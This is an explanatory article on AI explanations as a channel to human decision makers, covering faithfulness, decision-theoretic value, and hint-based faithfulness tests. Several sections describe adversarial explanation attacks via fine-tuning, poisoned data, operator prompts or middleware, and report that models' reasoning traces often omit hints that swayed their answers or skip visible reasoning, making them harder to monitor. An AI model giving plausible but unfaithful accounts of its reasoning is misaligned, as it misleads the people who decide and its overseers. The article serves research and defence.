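# Explanations as a Communication Channel Between AI Systems and the People Who Decide

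## How a decision passes from a model through an explanation to a person

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer model proposes an answer and a person decides what to do with it. This is done in medicine, lending, law and investment advice. The model usually also provides an explanation, which can be text, a set of scores or a picture that gives reasons or evidence for the answer. The person may have little else to go on, so the explanation can affect whether they accept a good answer or reject a bad one. For that reason, some researchers now study explanations as messages that a system produces and that pass through other software before a person reads them.

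Suppose a 58-year-old smoker describes chest pain to an AI system in a text chat. The system asks questions and, after the chat ends, drafts a note for a physician. In the note, it proposes acid reflux and gives its reasons in a short paragraph: the pain burns, follows meals and eases with antacids. The physician, who has never spoken to the patient, must accept or overrule the diagnosis.

The patient is imaginary, but the set-up is based on a real interface, the clinician cockpit, which Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built for an experimental Google system and describe in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The chat transcript is on the left of the screen, a four-part note is in the middle, and a draft message to the patient is on the right. The note covers the patient's own report, the measurable findings, the assessment and the plan. The physician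 can edit the note, send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, and remains accountable for the outcome.

In the United States, the legal status of such software depends partly on what the physician can learn from it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the agency that regulates medical devices, covers four conditions that software for clinicians must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a device. One is that the software must enable clinicians to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

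### The loop in symbols

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, reduce the arrangement to one line:

x → AI model → (ŷ, e) → H → y_h

In this example, the model's input x is the patient's answers and record. The model returns a prediction ŷ (read "y-hat"), which is acid reflux, and an explanation e, which is the paragraph of reasons. H is the human who reads both, and y_h is the decision H makes. The symbol y, without the hat, is the right answer, which isn't available to the model or the physician at the time.

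The physician can go wrong by accepting ŷ when it differs from y, or by overruling ŷ when it is correct. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) lists a less obvious failure, in which the person rejects a wrong prediction but replaces it with another wrong answer. An explanation that makes the physician doubt "reflux" has only partly succeeded if the physician then wrongly diagnoses a pulled muscle.

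Fan and colleagues describe the explanation, e, as the AI-to-human communication channel through which the person, H, interprets the model's reasoning and decides whether to accept its output, ŷ. The explanation channel is thus the route by which an account of the model's reasons or evidence reaches the person who decides. Vadillo and colleagues had already studied people who judge an input, a classification and an explanation together, but the attacker in their framework tampers with the input, x. Fan and colleagues hold x and ŷ fixed and ask what someone could do by manipulating only e.

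In their line, H receives only ŷ and e, but a real decision maker often sees some of x as well. The physicians who helped design the cockpit asked for the original transcript. With it, they can check the explanation, for instance by seeing whether the patient really mentioned antacids. But even the full transcript cannot show them why the model predicted reflux.

### Kinds of explanation

For the patient with chest pain, the common kinds might look like this:

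| Kind | What the person receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction | Pain after meals +0.41, relief from antacids +0.28, smoker −0.12 |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would have changed the prediction | "Had the pain come on while climbing stairs, the model would have proposed angina." |
| Post-hoc text | Prose that the system composes after the prediction, to account for it or justify it | "Burning pain that follows meals and eases with antacids is typical of reflux." |
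| Reasoning trace | The text that a language model writes before its answer | "Smoker, 58, so consider the heart. Pain follows meals, antacids help. But antacids can seem to help angina too, and there is no ECG. Reflux still likelier." |
| Summary of a trace | A shorter account of the trace, often the work of a second model | "Compared cardiac and digestive causes and found reflux more likely." |

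The rows overlap because a post-hoc explanation is any explanation that comes after the prediction, which includes most attribution scores and counterfactuals. Vadillo and colleagues also list explanations by example, which compare a case with typical members of the predicted class, and explanations by rule, such as a chain of if-then statements.

A sentence can also look like one of these kinds of explanation without being produced by its method. Attribution scores normally come from a calculation on the model, but Fan and colleagues treat feature attribution and counterfactual reasoning as styles in which a language model can write. One of their examples attributes an investment recommendation to the client's age, income stability and long-term goals. To a reader this looks like a report of what drove the prediction, but it may not be based on any such calculation.

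### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without accurately reporting what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing faithfulness with plausibility, and that this was dangerous. They defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still defines faithfulness in nearly the same words. It also treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the substitute tests rest on different assumptions.

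The meaning of "plausibility" is less settled. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) ties it to the user's understanding of how the model works, so it depends on that user's knowledge and biases. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it is convincing about the prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Their definition is more useful for decisions because it allows for the most important case, a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

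Suppose the model proposed reflux mainly because the patient had booked through a digestive-disease clinic. The paragraph about burning pain and antacids is then plausible but unfaithful. A feature attribution that ranked the clinic first would be faithful but would seem absurd to the physician. The physician is better off receiving the attribution, because it gives them a reason to distrust the prediction and order a heart test. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

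Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, however carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A faithful explanation also does not make the prediction right. It can be an accurate account of bad reasoning, and such an account is often welcome.

### Where distortion can enter

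An explanation can go wrong at four points between the model and the decision: when the system produces it, when it passes through operators' instructions and intermediate software, when it is worded and displayed, and when the person reads it.

*Production.* Some systems use a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It learns what a good justification looks like, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not guarantee faithfulness. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) extended this concern to large language models in general, arguing that their training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Training can have this effect without anyone intending it, but someone could also cause it deliberately. Fan and colleagues list malicious fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and poisoned training data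 among the ways to change how a model argues.

Other parties can shape an explanation before it reaches the reader. An operator, the hospital or company that builds a product on a model, can give the model standing instructions about the length, tone and form of every explanation. The model applies these instructions as it writes, and the reader seldom sees them. Fan and colleagues describe a clinical tool that keeps its prompt templates and explanation style in one central configuration, so a single act of tampering could affect every clinician who uses it. In their other scenario, middleware (software between the model and the screen) rewrites a financial assistant's explanations but leaves its predictions unchanged.

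Ordinary products also change the message, for good reasons. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, the reasoning text that developers can retrieve is always a summary written by a different model, and many recent models omit it unless the developer asks for it. The response includes the full reasoning only in encrypted form. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models similarly return summaries of their thoughts but not the raw thoughts. OpenAI does not show the reasoning text of its current models through its API. Its openly released gpt-oss models do expose the raw reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to show end users a summary screened by another model instead, because the raw text might contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions.

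These precautions are sensible, but they mean the reader gets a second author's version of the trace. In the table above, the summary omits the two facts the physician would most want: antacids can seem to relieve angina, and there is no ECG.

*Wording and display.* An AI system can present the same recommendation with a journal citation, a formula, a compliment to the user or a chart. Fan and colleagues sort these choices by reasoning mode, evidence type, communication style and presentation format. Layout can mislead even when every sentence is accurate, for instance when the reasons for a reflux diagnosis fill the screen and the clinician has to click to learn that the ECG is missing. The FDA guidance recommends that software put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overload, and tell the clinician about missing or unexpected input data.

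What a person takes from a text depends on their time, knowledge and expectations. The FDA guidance discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to do nothing because no prompt came. The agency does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet its condition on independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review.

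Any of these kinds of distortion may be deliberate or accidental. According to Fan and colleagues, earlier research attributed misplaced trust to model errors or benign design flaws. They also consider an attacker who wants the decision to go wrong. In an "adversarial explanation attack", as they call it, the attacker leaves the input, the prediction and the choices on the screen unchanged, but frames the explanation so that people keep trusting a wrong prediction. The attacker cannot directly control how readers think, and has to exploit their habits through the text and software they see. Fan and colleagues also tested such framings on human participants.

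The physician may be unable to tell an attack from an accident, since the words on the screen could be identical, but the difference matters a great deal to whoever runs the system. A hospital can check a sample of its ordinary cases to roughly estimate how often explanations mislead by accident. That sample is much less useful for assessing the risk from an attacker, who can wait for the wrong predictions that matter and rewrite the text when the checks change. Some cases fall between attack and accident, as when an operator instructs a model to sound confident and reassuring because users like it, and may not intend to deceive anyone.

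### Why integrity means more than an unaltered message

Integrity has a narrower meaning in data security. NIST's *integrity*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as guarding information against improper modification or destruction, which includes ensuring its authenticity. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces a note from a security standard for industrial control systems. According to the note, the term covers the constancy of data values and confidence in them, but not what the values represent or whether their source is trustworthy.

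An explanation can pass that test and still do damage. The hospital could cryptographically sign the paragraph about reflux and prove that it reached the physician exactly as the model produced it, but this would not help the physician if the paragraph made a mistaken diagnosis look sound. Altering an explanation can even be useful, as when a filter removes a citation to an article that does not exist. Fan and colleagues argue that a misleading or overly persuasive explanation can distort judgment, so they treat integrity as a property of the whole communication.

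Channel integrity, in this wider sense, is the degree to which the explanation a person receives lets them judge the prediction correctly. It depends on the reader, so the same note may serve a cardiologist well but a first-year resident badly.

Integrity also differs from faithfulness, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system explains its text classifications by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model works, but users would still do better with them, because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the right answers. By the definition above, this channel has high integrity and no faithfulness. But its usefulness depends entirely on a correlation that users cannot see, and they would have no warning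 if it stopped holding. A faithful explanation at least gives them something about the model itself to examine.

### Trust and reliance

The loop ends with an action, y_h, which is distinct from the person's trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system or its answer, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Fan and colleagues have each participant rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they are to rely on the answer given the explanation, and they record this score as T, separately from y_h. Reliance is what the person does with the prediction. It can be observed in the cockpit of Vedadi and colleagues, where the physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up, and may edit the note first.

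People often act in line with what they think of an explanation, but not always. A physician who finds the case for reflux convincing may still order an ECG, because missing a heart attack is far more harmful than running an unnecessary test. Overreliance means accepting a wrong prediction, whatever the person thought of the explanation. If the patient's pain did come from the heart, a physician who rated the note 3 out of 7 but signed it because the waiting room was full overrelied on it just as much as a colleague who rated it 7 and signed it.

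## How much an explanation can add to a decision

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) measures how well an explanation communicates a classifier's decision. A classifier labels a text, for instance as a favourable or unfavourable film review. An explainer sees the text and the label and picks out a few words as its message. A layperson sees only those words and guesses the label. The message succeeds if the guess matches the classifier's label, even if that label is wrong, and the communication success rate is the share of texts with a successful message. People or programs can play the explainer and the layperson.

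In one test, two people guessed the labels of 200 film reviews from jumbled clouds of words. With the most successful explainer, which sent only 2.7 words per review on average, their guesses matched the classifier's label 96.75% of the time but the true label only 89.25% of the time. So in at least 7.5% of their guesses they repeated the classifier's mistake, and the test counted these guesses as successes.

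A high success rate can also come from a private code. An explainer and a program playing the layperson, if trained together, could settle on "the" as the word for a favourable review. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins banned such common words from the messages and, by the end of training, showed the explainer the classifier's label only 20% of the time. Even so, when the task was instead to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the layperson program recovered 93.5% of the classifier's labels from the messages, while people recovered 58%.

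### From a matching guess to a better decision

The game is a reasonable way to test whether people can tell what a model did, but the physician has to work out what is wrong with the patient. If the patient's pain comes from the heart, a note that leads the physician to "reflux" counts as a complete success in the game, even though the wrong diagnosis would be disastrous for the patient.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They take their method from statistical decision theory, which starts by writing the decision down as a problem with four parts:

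- The state, s, is the fact that matters and that the person doesn't know yet, such as whether the pain comes from the heart.
- The action, a, is what the person can do, such as ordering an ECG or sending the patient home with antacids.
- The payoff, u(a, s), is a number for how good each action is in each state.
- The signal, v, is whatever the person sees before acting. It may include the input x, the prediction ŷ and the explanation e.

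Another input to the method is how often each signal occurs together with each state. Guo and colleagues call this joint distribution the information model.

Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows the information model, revises the probabilities correctly after every signal and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Two averages describe how well this reasoner does:

R∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

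R_V = E over v of ( max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] )

R∅ is the rational baseline, where the reasoner knows only how common each state is and has to choose one action for every case. R_V is the rational benchmark, where the reasoner sees the signal first and can choose a different action for each signal. No human or machine that sees the same signal can do better on average. The value of information is Δ = R_V − R∅, which is positive only if the signal sometimes changes which action is best.

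*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that Δ is never negative, because the reasoner can always ignore the signal. The idea goes back to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected payoff. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions, including that the agent's choice does not affect the state. The guarantee can fail in games, where players respond to one another.

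### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

One might expect the benchmark to rise when the reasoner receives an explanation on top of x and ŷ. According to Proposition 1 in the paper by Guo and colleagues, it stays exactly where it was:

R(x, ŷ, e) = R(x, ŷ)

The reason is that the system computes e from x and ŷ, so anyone who has both could, in principle, compute e too. Decision theorists call e a "garbling" of x and ŷ, meaning a signal that someone could produce from them, perhaps with random noise added, without learning anything more about the state. A blurred photocopy, for example, is a garbling of the original page.

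The proof relies on a result by the statistician David Blackwell. *Comparison of Experiments* counts one source of evidence as more informative than another if it permits results at least as good in every possible decision problem. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a general proof that this holds exactly when the second source is a garbling of the first. The reasoner can produce the full set of x, ŷ and e from x and ŷ alone, and can get back to x and ŷ by discarding e. Each set is therefore a garbling of the other, so neither can have a higher benchmark.

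By the same argument, if x contains everything the model used, the prediction ŷ adds nothing for the ideal reasoner either. This holds even for a model that reads X-rays better than most physicians do, because the ideal reasoner already knows how often every pattern in an X-ray goes with disease. Real physicians don't, so both the prediction and the explanation can help them. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers this kind of explanation is assuming that the reader is not fully rational.

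Proposition 1 assumes that the explanation is computed from x and ŷ alone. If the system finds an old ECG that the physician has never seen and mentions it in the note, the note contains new evidence, which could help even an ideal reasoner. To apply the proposition, one would have to include the ECG in x and give it to the reasoner too. Random variation in the wording makes no difference if it is unrelated to what is wrong with the patient.

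An appendix to the paper describes some less than ideal readers. One works from a noisier version of x, like a physician who skims the transcript. An explanation can help this reader if it is easier to learn from than x. Another has all the right beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. This reader can judge whether the prediction is correct by comparing the features the explanation highlights with the ones they think matter. A reader who has no idea how symptoms relate to diseases, or how often the model is right, can't use an explanation in either of these ways. For them, the explanation would have to give information about the state directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

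### Three values for one explanation

Since e cannot raise the benchmark, Guo and colleagues ask how much a person could gain if the explanation helped them use x as well as possible. They define three quantities and suggest estimating them in this order.

The *theoretical value*, R(x) − R∅, is the gain from using the input perfectly rather than ignoring it. It is the same for every explanation method because it doesn't depend on the explanation. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* describes this ceiling as a property of the task. If the ceiling is low, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations, because even perfect use of the input would barely beat making the same decision in every case.

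To compare particular methods, Guo and colleagues split the theoretical value into what an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone and what the reasoner could gain only by consulting x.

The *human-complementary value* is R(x) − R(a_H), where a_H stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation. R(a_H) is what an ideal reasoner could achieve by seeing only those decisions, and it measures how much useful information people are already using. If it is close to R(x), an explanation can add little. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a new kind of explanation that highlights the features that give the model information missing from people's own judgments. In a house-price experiment designed so that people's judgments would lack some of the model's information, these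 highlights together with ordinary attribution scores cut people's average percentage error by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for the scores alone.

The *behavioural value* of an explanation is real people's average payoff with it minus their average payoff without it, ideally measured in a randomised experiment. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than the best fixed policy, in which case telling them how common each state is might help as much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations improved people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 7 to 10 percentage points. Explanations made almost no difference to judging whether product reviews were positive, a task where they contained little that people weren't already using.

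The medical example uses chest X-rays from a large hospital database. The state is whether the patient has heart dysfunction, with blood tests used as the ground truth. The action is whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The theoretical value is about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so explanations could help.

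Guo and colleagues then compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the disease from the X-ray. Two were feature attributions, made with the popular methods LIME and SHAP. The other two showed the physician a similar past case, one with the same label from the model and one with a different label. The similar cases were worth more on their own than the attribution scores, but all four explanations were worth far less than 0.12. A physician who saw only the explanation would miss most of what they could learn from the X-ray.

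The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. At face value, the radiologists' decisions captured almost none of the possible gain. This is weak evidence about their skill, because the researchers used simple rules to infer the decisions from written radiology reports, and the radiologists who wrote those reports weren't deciding on biopsies.

### An honest channel and a tampered one

The size of these effects is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. Accepting a right answer pays +1, accepting a wrong one pays −1, and overruling the model pays 0. The reader cannot make sense of the input and has only the answer and its explanation. Explanations look sound for 90% of the right answers and for 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 cases:

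| | Explanation looks sound | Explanation looks unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong answers (20) | 8 | 12 |

A reader who always accepts gains 80 and loses 20, an average of 0.60 per case. A reader who accepts only when the explanation looks sound gains 72 and loses 8, an average of 0.64. No other rule does better, because only 8 of the 20 answers with unsound-looking explanations are right. The value of information is therefore 0.04. A reader who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would average 0.80, so the explanations provide a fifth of the possible improvement.

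Suppose someone tampers with the channel so that the explanation of every wrong answer looks sound, while the model's answers stay the same. A reader who follows the old rule now accepts every wrong answer, including the 12 that used to look suspicious, and still rejects 8 right ones. The reader gains 72 and loses 20, so the average falls to 0.52, which is worse than having no explanations.

A reader who knows about the tampering can do better. Of the 92 answers that now have sound-looking explanations, 72 are correct, so they are still worth accepting. All 8 answers with unsound-looking explanations are correct. The best policy is therefore to accept every answer, for an average of 0.60. Knowing about the attack prevents the loss but doesn't restore the 0.04 that the honest explanations added.

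Most readers would suspect tampering without being sure of it. If the attacker disguises only a share q of the 12 suspicious cases, the old rule yields 0.64 − 0.12q, which is better than always accepting as long as q is below one third. Above one third, the reader does better by ignoring the explanations, even though most of them may be untouched.

The loss can also be divided by its cause. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Under tampering, the unsuspecting reader accepts 92 answers out of 100, when accepting all 100 would be best. The best possible choice of 92 answers to accept would earn about 0.555. About 0.045 of the 0.08 shortfall therefore comes from accepting too few answers, and about 0.035 from choosing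 the wrong ones to reject. The reader followed the model too rarely overall, even though they overrelied on it in every case where it was wrong.

### How the example fits Proposition 1

The honest explanations help here because the reader can't use x. An ideal reasoner who had x could work out the honest explanation themselves, so they would earn at least 0.64 even if they were shown no explanation, or a tampered one they could ignore. The tampering harms people who can't examine the case themselves and so depend on the explanation.

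The drop to 0.52 doesn't contradict the rule that information never has negative value. The rule applies to a reasoner who knows how often each signal goes with each state, but the unsuspecting reader is still using the old frequencies.

To disguise every wrong answer, the attacker has to know which answers are wrong. If the attacker learns this from something outside x, such as a later test result, the explanation is no longer a garbling of x and ŷ, and Proposition 1 does not apply. Even an ideal reasoner could then learn from the explanation, because an unsound-looking one would prove that the answer was right.

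The tampered explanation still carries some statistical information for the same reason. Mutual information measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before the reader sees the explanation, their uncertainty about whether the answer is right is about 0.72 bits. The honest explanation removes about 0.15 bits of it, and the tampered one about 0.03. Those 0.03 bits don't improve the reader's decision, because they come from cases in which the reader learns for certain that the answer is right, and this reader was going to accept it anyway.

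Whether information is useful also depends on the payoffs. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 5 instead of 1, as might be true if the wrong answer sends a heart patient home:

| Reader | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy without explanations | 0.60 (always accept) | 0 (always overrule) |
| Honest explanations, accepts if sound | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Tampered explanations, same rule | 0.52 | −0.28 |
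| Tampered explanations, reader knows | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With the higher cost, the honest explanations are worth 0.32 instead of 0.04, and the same tampering does far more harm. The information that survives the tampering also becomes useful, because a reader who knows about the tampering can earn 0.08 by accepting only the 8 answers whose explanations look unsound.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, the ranking reverses. Honest explanations are then worth nothing, because an answer with a sound-looking explanation still has a one in ten chance of being wrong, which is too risky to accept. The tampered ones are still worth 0.08 to a reader who knows exactly how the attacker works. By Blackwell's definition, neither channel is more informative than the other, since each is better for some decisions. The 0.08 is unreliable in practice, because an attacker who saw readers accepting answers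 with unsound-looking explanations could start attaching such explanations to wrong answers. A sender with interests of its own raises a separate problem.

### What the method requires

To calculate any of these values, a researcher needs a true state, a payoff function and labelled data, and each can be hard to get.

The true state has to be something people can eventually check. This is manageable when a blood test can provide the answer, although in the X-ray example blood tests are only a proxy for heart disease. Checking is harder when an investor is choosing among start-ups whose success may look nothing like past successes. Guo and colleagues accept that past data may be a poor guide to such decisions and that explanations may play a different role in them.

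Payoffs are often disputed. A doctor may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a young patient than in an old one. When there are only two possible states and two actions, the payoffs matter because they set a threshold for how likely one state must be before the person switches actions. In the worked example, the reader should accept an answer that is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty for an error is 1, but the threshold rises to 83% if the penalty is 5. If the right threshold is unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation across the whole range of thresholds and looking at the worst case.

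Hullman describes a related mistake in user studies, in which researchers score participants by a rule they didn't disclose. If a participant thinks the penalty for an error is 5 and the researcher assumes it is 1, the participant will reject many answers that the researcher wanted them to accept. The participant will look irrational in the data, although they were only solving a different problem.

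Nobody knows the information model in advance, so it must be estimated from labelled data. This is especially hard for X-rays and free text. No two X-rays are identical, so a naive calculation would pair each image with one outcome and imply that an ideal reasoner could predict everything perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the results on cases they had held back. The ceiling they report is therefore an estimate that depends on the grouping.

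The data may also leave out things the person knows. A physician who can see that the patient is sweating and pale has information the model lacks, so the true ceiling is higher than R(x). Guo and colleagues suggest partly remedying this by adding people's decisions to the signal, since whatever they noticed should be reflected in those decisions.

Some objections concern the purpose of explanations more than their measurement. A reader who commented on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that correctly tells a student she would probably regret majoring in physics, and explains that the department mistreats women. She might enrol anyway, out of indignation, and end up worse off as measured by regret. The explanation would then have negative behavioural value, even though it told her something she had every right to know. Hullman agreed that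 a fuller account should cover cases like this, where the payoff function leaves out part of what the person cares about.

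## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

A physician who reads in a model's explanation that burning pain and relief from antacids point to reflux will probably assume that these symptoms led the model to its answer. Nobody can watch the model decide, so researchers test that assumption by changing something about the case, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation gave a reader any reason to expect that result.

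### The hint test

A common test for language models goes back to 2023, when Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues to reasoning questions, such as an answer that a supposed expert had suggested. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention the cues.

In such a test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very likely caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of these switches where the explanation mentions the hint. With the chest-pain patient, a researcher could rerun the chat and change only the clinic that took the booking. If the diagnosis moved from reflux to angina and neither note mentioned the clinic, both notes would have left out the fact that changed the diagnosis.

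In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace that looks long and careful is not evidence that it is complete.

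In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The trace mentioned the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of a model's influenced answers, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was somebody's opinion of the answer, the trace left it out almost half the time. In a hospital, such a hint could be another doctor's guess in a referral letter, and a physician would want to know if the model had simply followed that guess.

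A person or program has to decide whether a passage counts as mentioning the hint. When Young judged the same 10,276 cases by three automatic methods, the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about somebody's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore come from the scoring, though a 50-point gap between two models in the same study is probably real.

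These scores describe the trace, but many readers see only the answer that follows it. In Young's experiment, a keyword count found that about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the trace and the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. In 55.4% of them, the trace acknowledged the hint and the answer didn't. Keywords are a crude measure, since a trace can mention a hint only to dismiss it, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

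In another version of the test, experimenters write the reason into the trace themselves, so they know it appeared there. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a sentence telling the model to leave Einstein out of its answer. Some versions gave a mild reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others declared a hatred of humans. The experimenters then checked whether the model disclosed the planted reason. As the title indicates, the traces influenced the models' answers, but the models did not disclose this.

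A model's reasoning often doesn't appear in the trace it displays. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a displayed trace is a less complete record than it used to be. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked without written steps to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only six-minute problems.

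### What a missing mention proves

A trace that leaves out the hint may still show how the model got from the question to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) points out that a hint can change the written steps without appearing in them. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes that nobody could transport a coin along a sea of mercury because the coin would sink or get stuck. When the prompt includes a professor's hint, the model writes different steps and doesn't mention the professor. The hint test scores these steps as unfaithful, though they may well have produced the answer.

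Other tests check whether the answer depends on the steps, for instance by replacing the steps with meaningless filler to see whether the answer changes. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports that for some models, such tests rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test.

Both verdicts can be right about the same text. The steps may lead to the conclusion even though the hint determines which steps the model writes. A physician could check every line of such an argument and never learn that a colleague's guess had determined what the model argued for. If the referral letter had contained a different guess, the model might have argued just as fluently for angina.

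### Using an explanation to predict the model

The hint test is also limited in practice because it needs models that fall for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that newer models do so less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. They propose a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. If an explanation shows what the model's decision depends on, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will do in similar cases.

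In the experiment, a model received a description of a case and answered a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a patient had heart disease, then explained its answer. The researchers then picked a second patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. A second model, the predictor, received the first patient's description and the first model's answer. It predicted what the first model would answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

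The difference in the predictor's accuracy is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%:

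NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

The explanations therefore removed about 35% of the predictors' errors, after subtracting any new errors they caused. A score of 1 would mean the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean they caused more errors than they removed.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model had a positive score, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also a small model. Explanations improved with size among the weakest models, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

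No explanation could have scored 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8%. Qwen3-32B's actual score was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

The averages don't show how much scores varied by subject. Explanations scored 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made its choices harder to predict.

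### Whether models know something about themselves

An explanation might help a predictor without containing any information specific to the model that wrote it. The predictors overestimated how often answers would change. When the first model's answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Perhaps any decent argument for the original answer would have had the same effect.

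To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and a longer tenure, the two models made different predictions. All five predictors were right with the model's own explanation and wrong with the other model's.

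Across the five model families, a model's own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 points higher than the substitutes. The advantage held even when a stronger model wrote the substitutes, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the substitutes still scored roughly nine tenths as high. For the GPT-5 family, they scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the model's own explanations. Another model that knows only the case and the answer can therefore provide most of what helps the predictors, perhaps because different models weigh factors such as symptoms and salaries in similar ways.

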